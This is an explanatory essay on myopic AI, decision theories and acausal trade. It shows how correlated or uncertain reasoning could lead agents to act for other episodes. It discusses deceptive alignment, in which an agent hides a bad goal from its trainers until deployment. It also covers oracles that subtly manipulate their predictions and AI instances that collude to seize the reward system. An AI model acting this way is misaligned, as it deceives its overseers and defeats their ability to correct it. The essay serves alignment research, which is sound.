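# Acausal trade and myopic AI: why an agent that cares only about its current episode may still act for others, and how LCDT tries to prevent it

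## Episodes, myopia and decision theories

A myopic agent gives no weight to anything beyond its current task or stretch of activity. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, took up the idea in 2019 because myopia seemed to remove the motive for a kind of deception in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals afterwards. Acausal trade is an exchange of favours between agents who cannot affect each other but can predict each other. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. The two subjects are connected because an agent that cares only about the present may still do things that benefit other times and other agents, if it reasons about its choices in a certain way.

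### Episodes, reward and utility

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system acts, the training process scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. An episode is the stretch of behaviour whose reward the algorithm uses to reinforce the actions taken in it. It can be a game of chess or one attempt at a programming task. Suppose each game of chess is an episode, and a program could make a move in one game that made the next easier to win. The extra reward would reinforce the moves of the next game but not the earlier move that made it possible.

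*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) uses "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. For example, a chess program that gets reward for winning might come to value capturing pieces, and its utility would then depend on captures. In their own examples, Xu and Hubinger assume that the agent's utility is the same as its reward, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

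Myopic training similarly differs from myopic cognition. Training is myopic if it reinforces an action only for results within the current episode or step. Cognition is myopic if the agent gives no weight to effects beyond the episode when making decisions. A chess program whose goal was to win as many games as possible over its existence would, in most games, play exactly like one whose goal was to win the current game, and an algorithm that scores single games could not distinguish them. Xu and Hubinger therefore say that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not suffice for it. They also acknowledge that nobody has precisely defined myopic cognition. They start from time-limited myopia, in which the agent's utility counts only the current episode, whatever decision theory the agent uses.

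### Why myopia looked like a protection against deception

Deceptive alignment means behaving well in training to pursue other goals later. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, illustrate it with a robot that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Its trainers want it to reach corner A, at the top left, but the goal it has actually acquired is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and the trainers can modify the robot only after each of the first two. If the robot goes to B during training, the trainers change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three episodes. A robot that knows all this therefore pretends to want A until training ends.

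Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a strategy makes sense only if the agent has a goal that extends across parameter updates, understands that training selects it for some objective, and expects the threat of modification to go away eventually. The agent doesn't need to think of itself as the same agent after an update, as long as it cares about what its successors achieve.

If the robot instead has a time-limited, myopic version of its goal, it wants only to reach B in this episode. Reaching B now is worth 1 to it and later episodes are worth nothing, so it goes straight to B. Its goal is as wrong as before, but the trainers see the error in the first episode and can correct it. Myopia seemed to offer this protection because an agent that never gives up something now for a later gain has no reason to hide a bad goal. But Hubinger and colleagues left a gap. In a footnote to the condition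 about goals that span updates, they wrote that an agent would also qualify if it had some other way to get more value from defecting later than from defecting now. More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes the same risk of deception, in which an AI becomes aware of its situation and fakes good behaviour to avoid further changes to its goal.

Two months after the grid example, Hubinger (2019), writing as evhub in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, turned the observation into a proposal. Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Hubinger wanted a safety property that an overseer could verify by inspecting a model's internals, because verifying its behaviour would mean testing every possible input. Myopia was one candidate, because Hubinger describes a myopic agent as considering only how best to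 answer the single question it has been given, which leaves it nothing to gain from cooperating now and defecting later. Hubinger did not think myopia was enough to make a system safe, so the proposal pairs it with a task that would be safe if done well, such as imitating a human who can consult the model, and with adversarial training, in which the trainers look for situations that make the model misbehave.

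Other researchers had doubts from the start. In the comments, Abram Demski objected that even a system that looked only one second ahead might use up everything on Earth in the first half of that second, if this served its goal in the remaining half. This seems right, but it is a different danger from a system that bides its time. Another commenter, TurnTrout, thought the problem came from the incentive to gain power and that myopia was a poor fit for it. TurnTrout suggested having the model penalise itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective. Hubinger replied that for an imitator, at least, myopia makes the system more capable. A far-sighted imitator might output a blank string today to make the human easier to predict tomorrow.

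In *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) treats myopia as one case of a wider pattern, in which an agent optimises through some channels of influence and ignores others. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver known for going straight will win more often than one who picks the best move each round. The driver's strategy affects the payoff both through the moves and through what other drivers know about that strategy, but a round-by-round optimiser uses only the moves.

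Demski suspected that learning produces such "partial" agents by default. Suppose a neural network could make the next question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to the current one. The gain on the next question reinforces whatever parts of the network exploit the easy question, including parts that did nothing to make it easy, while the loss on the current question counts against the parts that gave the worse answer. Training therefore tends to remove the manipulation. Demski's argument was informal, and he noted an important exception. A network that contains its own optimiser could give myopic answers throughout training while having less myopic values.

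In the same post, Demski placed decision theories on this scale, with causal decision theory more partial than evidential decision theory because it recognises fewer channels of influence. On this view, an agent's myopia depends partly on which connections between its choice and the rest of the world it takes into account.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it.

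*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) represents a single decision with three nodes: a hidden state *s*, an action *a* and an outcome *e*. Arrows run from *s* to both *a* and *e*, and from *a* to *e*. The hidden state contains facts that the agent cannot observe when it decides, possibly including facts about the agent itself.

Intervening on a node means deleting the arrows into it, setting its value from outside, and recalculating only what lies downstream. A barometer shows how this differs from observing the node. Air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, so a falling needle is good evidence of a storm. But pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't make a storm more likely, because the needle's position then no longer depends on air pressure.

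Evidential decision theory (EDT) has the agent choose the act that would be the best news, counting what the act reveals about things it does not cause. Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Everitt and colleagues write the probability of an outcome under each theory as a sum over the possible hidden states:

EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

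CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The expression do(a) marks an intervention on the action node. In both theories, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. The formulas differ only in the last factor, because an EDT agent revises its beliefs about the hidden state based on the action it is considering and a CDT agent does not.

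### Newcomb's problem

That one factor decides Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if they predicted that the agent would take only that box. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) work through the case with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

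An EDT agent takes one box because it treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so it expects $990,000. If it takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, so it expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

A CDT agent reasons that the contents of the opaque box are already settled, so its choice can't change the probability *p* that the box is full. Taking only that box yields an expected *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both yields an expected *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both yields $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning and will usually have left the opaque box empty, in which case the agent gets $1,000.

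Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Many defenders of CDT hold that the problem rewards irrational people. The disagreement also arises with much less accurate predictors, since with these prizes an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

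Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In graph terms, an FDT agent also intervenes on a node, but the node represents the procedure's output. The physical act is downstream of that node, and so is the prediction, because the predictor modelled the same procedure. The expected values are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the FDT agent takes one. It does not believe that its choice affects the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum.

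EDT and FDT disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's decision procedure. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. A simple EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while CDT and FDT agents smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend dropping the example, partly because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear.

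Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, belongs to the same family as FDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces UDT to two ideas. First, an agent should evaluate each option by asking what would follow if its algorithm output that option. Second, it should choose a whole policy, a rule for what to do given each possible observation, without first updating on what it has observed.

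A variant of Newcomb's problem shows how updating on what it sees can leave an agent worse off. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first even after seeing the million. An EDT or CDT agent who saw two full boxes would take both, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the second box empty. An agent whose policy is to take only the second box, even when both are full, will usually find the million there. FDT and UDT are both unfinished, however. They need an account of what would be true if an algorithm produced an output other than the one it actually produces, and their authors say that no satisfactory account exists.

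### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The prisoner's dilemma can produce the same disagreement as Newcomb's problem, but with two agents who think alike instead of a predictor. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, two identical deterministic agents choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

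The CDT agent assigns a fixed probability *p* to its copy cooperating. Cooperating then earns it 2*p*, and defecting earns it 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 2*p* + 1, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. The EDT agent treats its own move as proof that its copy makes the same move, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. FDT and UDT agents also cooperate, because they reason that one algorithm determines both moves.

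The two players don't have to be identical for an EDT agent to cooperate. If the other player makes the matching choice with probability *q*, the agent expects 2*q* from cooperating and 3 − 2*q* from defecting, so it cooperates when *q* exceeds three quarters. At 90%, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

Soares and Fallenstein stress that each of these agents maximises only its own utility and cooperates out of a selfish desire for the higher payoff. Its cooperation also benefits its copy, even though the agent doesn't care about the copy.

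### Superrationality and acausal trade

Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality, which means cooperating because similar reasoners will make the same choice. He tested the idea on twenty friends in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). Each friend was to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice would apply in pairings with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would therefore receive $57 (19 × $3) if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

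Hofstadter argues that if reasoning alone determines an answer to this problem, it determines the same answer for every player, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly will both get 39. The players will therefore all choose C or all choose D. A player who sees this only needs to compare the $57 from everyone choosing C with the $19 from everyone choosing D. Each player must also rely on the others being rational, on the others relying on everyone else being rational, and so on.

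Fourteen of the twenty defected. They received $43 each, and the six cooperators received $15 each. Some of the cooperators had not followed Hofstadter's argument either; one had flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Hofstadter thought that his friends had missed the main point. But his argument depends on the players reasoning alike, and these twenty bright people did not, even with the same letter in front of them. A player who cooperated because he expected the others to do the same would have been wrong about most of them. The argument applies much better to copies of a computer program than it did to Hofstadter's friends.

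Agents can trade acausally even if they are not alike. *Acausal trade*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, although they may be unable to communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. One of them may live in the other's future. Suppose one agent values time and the other values space, and each might find itself in a universe rich in either. In a universe with plenty of space, the agent that values time can do little for itself but a great deal for the other. If each predicts that the other would return the favour in the opposite case, each expects to do better by serving the other's goal where its own is hard to serve.

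Agents that are alike can cooperate superrationally because each one's choice is evidence of the other's. Acausal trade relies on mutual prediction instead, and the agents may want quite different things. An agent that plans to cheat at the last moment gains nothing if its partner can predict the cheating and withhold its own side of the bargain. This demands a lot of each agent, which must judge how likely it is that a suitable partner exists, work out what that partner wants and how it will decide, and have something worthwhile to offer.

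The boundary is less sharp in practice. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) applies superrationality to civilisations elsewhere in a very large universe, whose values may differ from ours. He argues that taking their values into account makes it more likely that they take ours into account. This depends on the agents making decisions in similar ways, which they can do even if their goals differ.

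In a training run, the agent in one episode usually shares almost all its parameters with the agent in the episode before, and each may be able to work out how the other reasons. Time-limited myopia restricts only what an agent values, but the cooperators in the copy dilemma cooperated without valuing their copies at all. A myopic agent is in a comparable position in Xu and Hubinger's button problem, where pressing the button gains 1 point now but loses the next episode 10. LCDT, or Lonely Causal Decision Theory, which Adam Shimi and Hubinger proposed in 2021, tries to change how the agent reasons as well as what it wants. Whether such a change is needed, and whether it can work, depends on whether limiting what an agent cares about also limits what it acts for, which the original proposal for myopia did not address.

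## How correlated choices make an agent act for other episodes

The button problem tests whether an agent that cares only about the current episode will act only for the current episode. In each episode, the agent can press a button or refrain. Pressing gives +1 reward now and −10 in the next episode. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger want an agent that reliably presses, even though pressing loses more reward than it gains, because refraining stands in for deception. A deceptive agent also gives up something now so that a later episode goes better, and a myopic agent should have no reason to do that.

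Episodes in reinforcement learning don't normally affect each other's rewards, so a reader of the post found the button strange. The reply in the comments was that the button is meant to break this independence, because doing so can reveal non-myopic behaviour that would otherwise stay hidden.

### Expected values

The agent's utility is the reward from its own episode. It gains 1 if it presses and loses 10 if its predecessor, the agent in the previous episode, pressed. The penalty for its own press falls on its successor, so it ignores that penalty.

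A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability *p* to its predecessor having pressed. Pressing is worth 1 − 10*p* and refraining is worth −10*p*. Pressing is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so the agent presses. If every agent in the series uses CDT, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9.

An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's. Let *x* be the probability that the predecessor pressed given that this agent presses, and *y* the probability that the predecessor pressed given that this agent refrains. The two options are worth:

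Press: 1 − 10*x*

Refrain: −10*y*

The agent therefore refrains when *x* − *y* is greater than 1/10. With perfect correlation, *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so pressing is worth −9 and refraining is worth 0. The difference is the +9 gain from refraining that Xu and Hubinger give. An FDT or UDT agent gets the same figures when the agents are exact copies, because it reasons as if it were choosing for all of them at once.

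In one sentence of the post, agents who accept this reasoning press the button, but the argument clearly implies that they would refrain. The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version, since readers found two similar errors, which the authors corrected, saying that one came from a change to the set-up.

A gap of 1/10 between *x* and *y* requires only a slight correlation. If the two agents make the same choice with probability *q*, then *x* is *q* and *y* is 1 − *q*, and the EDT agent refrains whenever *q* exceeds 0.55. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, the threshold was 0.75. The button problem needs less correlation because the predecessor's restraint is worth ten times what the agent gives up by refraining, while the other player's cooperation in the dilemma is worth only twice what a player gives up by cooperating.

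### The first agent

An agent may also be unsure whether it has a predecessor. If it assigns probability *r* to having one, pressing is worth 1 − 10*rx* and refraining is worth −10*ry*, so it refrains when 10*r*(*x* − *y*) is greater than 1. With perfect correlation, it refrains whenever *r* is greater than 1/10.

The first agent gives up 1 by refraining and gets nothing in return, because it has no predecessor. But it may not know that it is first. If the correlation is perfect and the agent thinks there is an even chance that it has a predecessor, pressing is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and refraining is worth 0, so it refrains.

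If the first agent knew its place, it would press. This would also affect the agents after it. A second agent that knew it was second could work out that the first had pressed, and its own choice would then be no evidence about the first agent's. Both *x* and *y* would be 1, and the second agent would press too. The third could reason in the same way about the second, and so on down the series. Cooperation among EDT agents therefore depends on some uncertainty about where the series begins. (Uncertainty about position can also make a myopic agent refrain without any correlation, but that is a separate problem.)

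Knowing where the series ends undermines cooperation much less. A last agent that knew it was last would probably press, because it would have no successor to protect. But its choice wouldn't affect the earlier agents' rewards, and would be poor evidence of what agents that have successors would do.

### Stamp collectors and oracles

*Non-myopia stories* (Berglund, 2023) describes an AI that is rewarded each day for the stamps it collected that day. Today's collector reasons that yesterday's was similar and so made similar decisions. If today's collector works to increase tomorrow's stamps, this is evidence that yesterday's collector worked to increase today's. It therefore works for tomorrow, although it values only the stamps it gets today. Every collector except the first gains from this, and Berglund notes that even the first might take part because it assigns some probability to there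 having been earlier collectors.

The condition from the button problem applies here too. If helping tomorrow's collector means giving up *C* stamps today and yields *B* stamps tomorrow, the collector helps when *r* × (*x* − *y*) × *B* exceeds *C*. A collector that can produce only two stamps tomorrow for each one it gives up today needs *r* × (*x* − *y*) to exceed one half. The larger the gain relative to the sacrifice, the weaker the correlation needs to be.

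Berglund also describes an ordinary trade, in which someone offers the collector stamps today if it can credibly ensure that they will be paid tomorrow, so the collector takes steps to make sure the money arrives. A CDT collector would do this too if getting the stamps depended on what it did today. Changing the decision theory can't prevent this kind of trade, because the agent is acting for a later episode to get stamps in its own.

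An oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, can reason in the same way. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein treat each prediction as an episode, so a myopic oracle cares only about the accuracy of the prediction it is making. If it considers only what its answer causes, it has no reason to use that answer to influence other questions. If it also considers what its answer is evidence of, it might give a slightly worse prediction that helps its other predictions come true. That choice would be evidence that its other predictions help this one in the same way, and their help could add more to this prediction's accuracy than the choice takes away. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that an acausal decision theory can cancel out the benefits of myopia.

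Hudson and Treutlein consider this especially likely when the oracle expects more questions before the current one is resolved. Later answers can then still affect the outcome it predicted, so it can get help from successors as well as predecessors. Even an oracle that knew it was answering the first question could benefit, unlike the first stamp collector. They expect such oracles to be better at subtle, long-term manipulation than causal ones, which would be more likely to make overt self-fulfilling prophecies at critical moments.

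### Near-copies and bargains between unlike agents

In the cooperative solution to the button problem, an agent refrains from pressing because its choice is evidence about its predecessor's choice. This works even if nobody makes a deal. Xu and Hubinger introduce the solution as a deal, in which an agent agrees not to press if and only if its predecessor does not press. Taken literally, this deal would give the predecessor nothing, because it cares only about its own episode and its successor can't change the reward in that episode. No two agents have anything to exchange, since each agent's restraint benefits its successor, which can't return the benefit.

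Oesterheld's *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* (2017) makes the general point that an agent may have reason to help another agent that can never help it in return, because doing so makes it more likely that other agents in a similar position will help it.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) defends this kind of cooperation with distant civilisations. It too distinguishes such cooperation from acausal trade, in which each agent helps on condition that the other does.

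Their most helpful example for the button problem has three agents. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. Nguyen and Aldred believe that Alice should help Charlie and not Bob. This makes sense if each agent follows the rule of helping the agent whose choice is evidence about its own. By helping Charlie, Alice gets evidence that Bob is also following the rule and will therefore help her. The agents in the button problem form a line instead of a circle, but they can follow the same rule by each helping its successor, whose choice is evidence about its own.

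An agent will therefore cooperate because of correlation only if it believes that the other agents' choices vary with its own, that they face a similar decision, and that it gains at least as much from their help as it gives up by helping them. It doesn't have to predict any particular agent in detail.

A bargain between agents with different goals and designs does require such prediction, and each agent must also control something the other wants. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong considers oracles that are rewarded for different things. Each could shape its answer so that the other gets more reward, although neither cares about the other's reward. Armstrong adds that this is not true acausal trade, because whatever later provides the rewards will probably be able to see what each oracle did.

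Within a single training run, successive agents differ by at most a few parameter updates, so they can cooperate more easily through correlated choices than through bargaining. Bargaining matters more between different systems, which may be wrong to assume that others reason as they do. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) warns that a language model inclined towards superrationality might be exploited by models that are not. To cooperate, different models would also have to predict each other, which may take quite advanced abilities.

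### What deceptive agents could trade

The button gives agents reward, but it is less obvious what they would gain from each other's deception. Xu and Hubinger suggest two possible benefits. The first is that agents get to exist. If an agent reveals a bad goal during training, stochastic gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts its parameters, might make a large update, and the next agent would then be quite different. An agent that hides its goal lets the next one exist, just as its predecessors did for it. The second is the chance of being deployed, which is small for any particular agent but could have a vast expected benefit.

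Neither works as neatly as the +9 in the button problem. If an agent takes into account that it already exists when it makes a decision, its choice is no longer evidence about whether its predecessors preserved it, and an EDT agent has no reason to give anything up for something it knows it has received. Existence would motivate an updateless agent, or one unsure of its own situation.

Correlated choices are less likely to make an agent hide its goal until deployment, because the agents that make the sacrifice may not be the ones that benefit. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a robot goes through five episodes, and its trainers can modify it only after the first two. Suppose the robot uses EDT, wants only to reach corner B in the current episode, and knows which episode it is in. To hide its goal in the first two episodes, it would have to go to corner A and give up the only thing it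 values, and no other robot could make up for that. In the last three, it would have no reason to hide its goal because its trainers could no longer modify it. So it goes straight to B in the first episode. In the button problem, by contrast, every agent after the first can both make a sacrifice and benefit from another agent's.

The robot's reasoning would change if it couldn't tell whether training was over. Suppose an agent thinks that, if all agents like it hide their goals, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the deployed one. Suppose it also thinks that it would then gain 10,000 times what it loses by hiding. Its expected gain from hiding would be ten times the loss. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small probability of deployment could matter.

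An agent might also value deployment for its own sake. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research (2026), in *Fitness-Seekers*, distinguishes agents that want reward in the current episode from agents that want to be selected for deployment, even at the expense of reward. The second kind has a reason to hide a bad goal even without acausal reasoning, because being caught would keep it from being deployed. The first kind needs some way to cooperate across episodes if a single episode is too short for what it wants to do. Mallen thinks an agent whose episode contained only a small task would probably be unable to take control from people within that episode, but he calls collusion across episodes "a serious concern".

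### Demski's warning about bargaining

Demski (2019) saw the difficulty before Xu and Hubinger wrote about the button. In *Defining Myopia*, he gives each of an agent's decisions its own set of weights on the agent's rewards over time. In what he calls absolute myopia, each decision gives weight 1 to the next reward and 0 to all others. In episodic myopia, each decision gives weight 1 to every reward in its own episode and 0 to those outside it. A non-myopic agent can use the same weights for every decision, so its decisions all serve a single objective.

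Decisions with different weights can conflict, as two people's interests can, and can then gain by cooperating. Demski warns that if the decision points bargain for Pareto improvements (changes that make at least one party better off and none worse off), whether by ordinary or acausal trade, the agent moves back toward full agency, in which it pursues one objective through every available channel. To preserve myopia, he says, one must avoid decision theories that would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma or similar problems, which could be difficult.

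A series of 100 button episodes shows what he means. If every agent presses, the total reward is 100 − 99 × 10 = −890. A far-sighted agent that wanted the highest total would refrain 99 times and press in the last episode, for a total of 1. EDT agents that are perfectly correlated and don't know their positions refrain all 100 times, for a total of 0. They behave like the far-sighted agent in 99 of the 100 episodes, even though each cares only about its own episode. Someone who watched only their behaviour would be unlikely to notice that their goals were myopic.

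An agent that considers itself equally likely to be anywhere in the series expects −8.9 if everyone presses and 0 if everyone refrains, so before learning its place, each agent would agree to switch from everyone pressing to everyone refraining. The switch is not a Pareto improvement, however, because the first agent gets 0 instead of 1.

Demski also considers defining myopia as a refusal to make certain Pareto improvements. He finds this unsatisfying because it describes only what a myopic agent fails to do, not what it is trying to do. But the definition does show the downside of myopia, since the CDT agents who press are doing what Xu and Hubinger want, and nearly all of them are worse off as a result.

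### Whether the correlation is strong enough

Past agreement between agents doesn't show whether an agent's choice is good evidence about its predecessor's. If every agent in a training run has pressed so far, none of them has seen what tends to happen when an agent refrains, so each must estimate *y* by reasoning about why it might refrain. If an agent thinks of refraining as a random slip, its predecessor probably didn't make the same slip, and *y* is nearly as high as *x*. If it thinks it would refrain because of an argument that any similar agent would find convincing, *y* is much lower.

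Nguyen and Aldred quote the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who points out that EDT depends on the agent's conditional beliefs, which can differ from statistical frequencies. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, a person who notices a desire to smoke may already have all the evidence about the lesion that smoking would provide, so an EDT agent could smoke despite the statistics. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. It is less clear that a similar defence would remove the correlation between near-copies, because they share the reasoning that leads to the choice, and an agent usually can't know the result of its reasoning before finishing it.

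FDT's recommendation is less certain. Nguyen and Aldred point out that because the theory is unfinished, it is not clear how the logical connection between two copies extends to agents that are only nearly alike. Their best guess is that defenders of FDT at least want it to recommend cooperation in such cases. Successive agents in training are exact copies when no update has happened between their episodes, but even then they may receive different inputs.

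Weak correlations can also add up. Nguyen and Aldred argue that a small influence on each of very many agents can amount to a large total influence if the influences are somewhat independent. This doesn't apply to the original button problem, where the agent's reward depends on only one predecessor. But suppose that each of 1,000 earlier agents could reduce the agent's reward by 0.1 by pressing, and that the probability that each of them pressed is 2 percentage points lower if the agent refrains. Refraining is then associated with an expected gain of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2, which is more than the 1 the agent gives up.

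The doubt about correlation is much stronger for different systems than for successive agents in one run. Nguyen and Aldred allow that decision procedures may form clusters, correlated within each cluster but not between clusters. Models from different developers could easily belong to different clusters, but two agents that share nearly all their parameters and face the same button probably belong to the same one. Those two agents also need to agree only a little more than half the time.

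### Whether anyone can check

Oesterheld argues that agents cooperating through correlation don't need to find out whether the other side has done its part, though cooperation between people often depends on this. It therefore doesn't matter that an agent in one episode may have no record of the previous one. A player in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy doesn't need to check what the copy did, as long as the player knows before choosing that the copy reasons similarly.

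An EDT agent would stop cooperating if, before choosing, it could check what its predecessor had done. Suppose it saw that its predecessor had refrained. Then *x* and *y* would both be 0, pressing would be worth 1 and refraining 0, and the agent would press. It would also press if it saw that its predecessor had pressed. Nguyen and Aldred raise a similar possibility about distant superintelligences, which might already know everything we do and so learn nothing about us from their own choices. Showing each agent a record of the previous episode might stop an EDT agent from cooperating. It would not stop an updateless (UDT) agent, which would compare the policy of always refraining with the policy of always pressing, and would refrain whatever it saw.

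Bargains are more vulnerable to cheating. Mallen considers agents that each care only about the reward for a single action, and asks whether they could collude to seize control of the reward system. Once some of them had control, they would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier agents that had helped. This is the problem of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he can rely on the traveller to pay after reaching town. The agents also face a free-rider problem. If every agent will be rewarded whether or not it helped, each does better by letting the others risk getting caught.

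Mallen doesn't find either obstacle very reassuring. Once the agents controlled the reward, they would give up almost nothing by repaying the others, so even a slight regard for them, or a habit of making deals that require little and bring large benefits, might be enough to make them do it. The agents in control could also try to reward each of the others according to its contribution, although they might judge the contributions badly. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen says that one reward-seeking instance would happily report another to gain reward for itself, but he still expects sufficiently capable AIs to find ways to pool their efforts. His argument is speculative and relies partly on agents having motives beyond their own reward. The agents in the button problem can cooperate without such motives if they are similar enough and use a decision theory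 that counts their similarity as a reason to cooperate.

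## Not knowing which episode one is in

In the original button problem, a CDT agent presses the button because nothing it does can change what its predecessor did. The same agent may refrain if it doesn't know where in the series it is. This is a case of anthropic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which episode one is in, or which copy or simulation one is. An agent with this uncertainty has to weigh what its act would cause in each position it might be in, and in some of those positions the agent itself would suffer a loss that otherwise falls on others.

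### A penalty after timestep 1000

*Open Problems with Myopia* includes a second version of the button. Pressing still gives +1 now, but the −10 goes to every agent after timestep 1000 instead of to the next agent (each timestep is one episode). An agent that knew it was at timestep 5 would press, since the penalty would not apply to it. One that knew it was at timestep 1500 would refrain, since its own press would give it −10 along with the +1.

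An agent that gives probability *r* to being after timestep 1000 expects pressing to be worth 1 − 10*r* more than refraining, so it refrains if *r* is greater than 10%. This calculation doesn't rely on any correlation between the agents' choices. Other agents' presses may hurt the agent a great deal, but they hurt it equally whether or not it presses, so they don't affect its decision.

The example depends on the penalty reaching the agent that pressed. If a press harmed only agents in later episodes, a CDT agent would press no matter how unsure it was about which episode it was in, because its own press could not harm it.

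The 10% threshold is easy to reach. An agent that considers itself equally likely to be at any of 1,112 timesteps assigns a probability of just over 10% to being in one of the last 112, so it refrains. The first 1,000 agents then each give up a point for the benefit of the last 112, although each cares only about its own episode.

Telling each agent its timestep would end this, provided the agent believed it. Xu and Hubinger also mention a design by Cohen and colleagues in which the agent plans using only its most probable model of the world. Such an agent would ignore a 30% chance of being after timestep 1000 and press the button. But a commenter objected that this doesn't help if the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation. An agent that assigned a 60% probability to being in a simulation would plan as if it were certain of it.

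Xu and Hubinger apply the example to an agent that can't tell training from deployment, which might deceive because it expects to gain more than it loses. A CDT agent would do this only if revealing a bad goal in deployment would hurt it within the same episode. That could happen if developers responded to a bad goal in training by modifying later agents, but in deployment by shutting the agent down immediately. Suppose the agent would lose ten times as much from a shutdown as it would gain by pursuing its goal openly. It would then hide the goal whenever it thought the chance that it was in deployment was above 10%, and since it can't tell the difference, it would also hide the goal in training.

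### Swapped actions

Xu and Hubinger's other example is a prisoner's dilemma between two myopic agents, Alice and Bob. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice defects | 2, −1 | −1, −1 |

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only their own move. With these numbers, Alice gets −1 whatever she does if Bob defects, so defecting is strictly better for her only when Bob cooperates.

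In a variant of the game, there is a 50% chance that the environment swaps Alice's and Bob's actions, rewarding each as if they had done what the other did. If Alice cooperates and Bob defects, she gets −1 without a swap and 2 with one, which averages 0.5. Averaging every cell this way gives a new table.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice defects | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

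Alice now does better by cooperating, whatever Bob does. She gets 1 instead of 0.5 if he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects. The same is true of Bob, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

This result doesn't depend on the tie in the first table. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the dilemma, defecting is strictly better in both cases without a swap, but a 50% chance of a swap also makes cooperating better in both (2 against 1.5, and 1.5 against 1). In either game, any swap probability above one third is enough to make cooperating better.

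Alice has reason to cooperate because her defection may well harm her. She doesn't need to resemble Bob or predict what he will do. Xu and Hubinger compare her situation to John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Behind the veil, people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it, so they have selfish reasons to choose rules that are good for others.

### The STOP and DEFERENCE buttons

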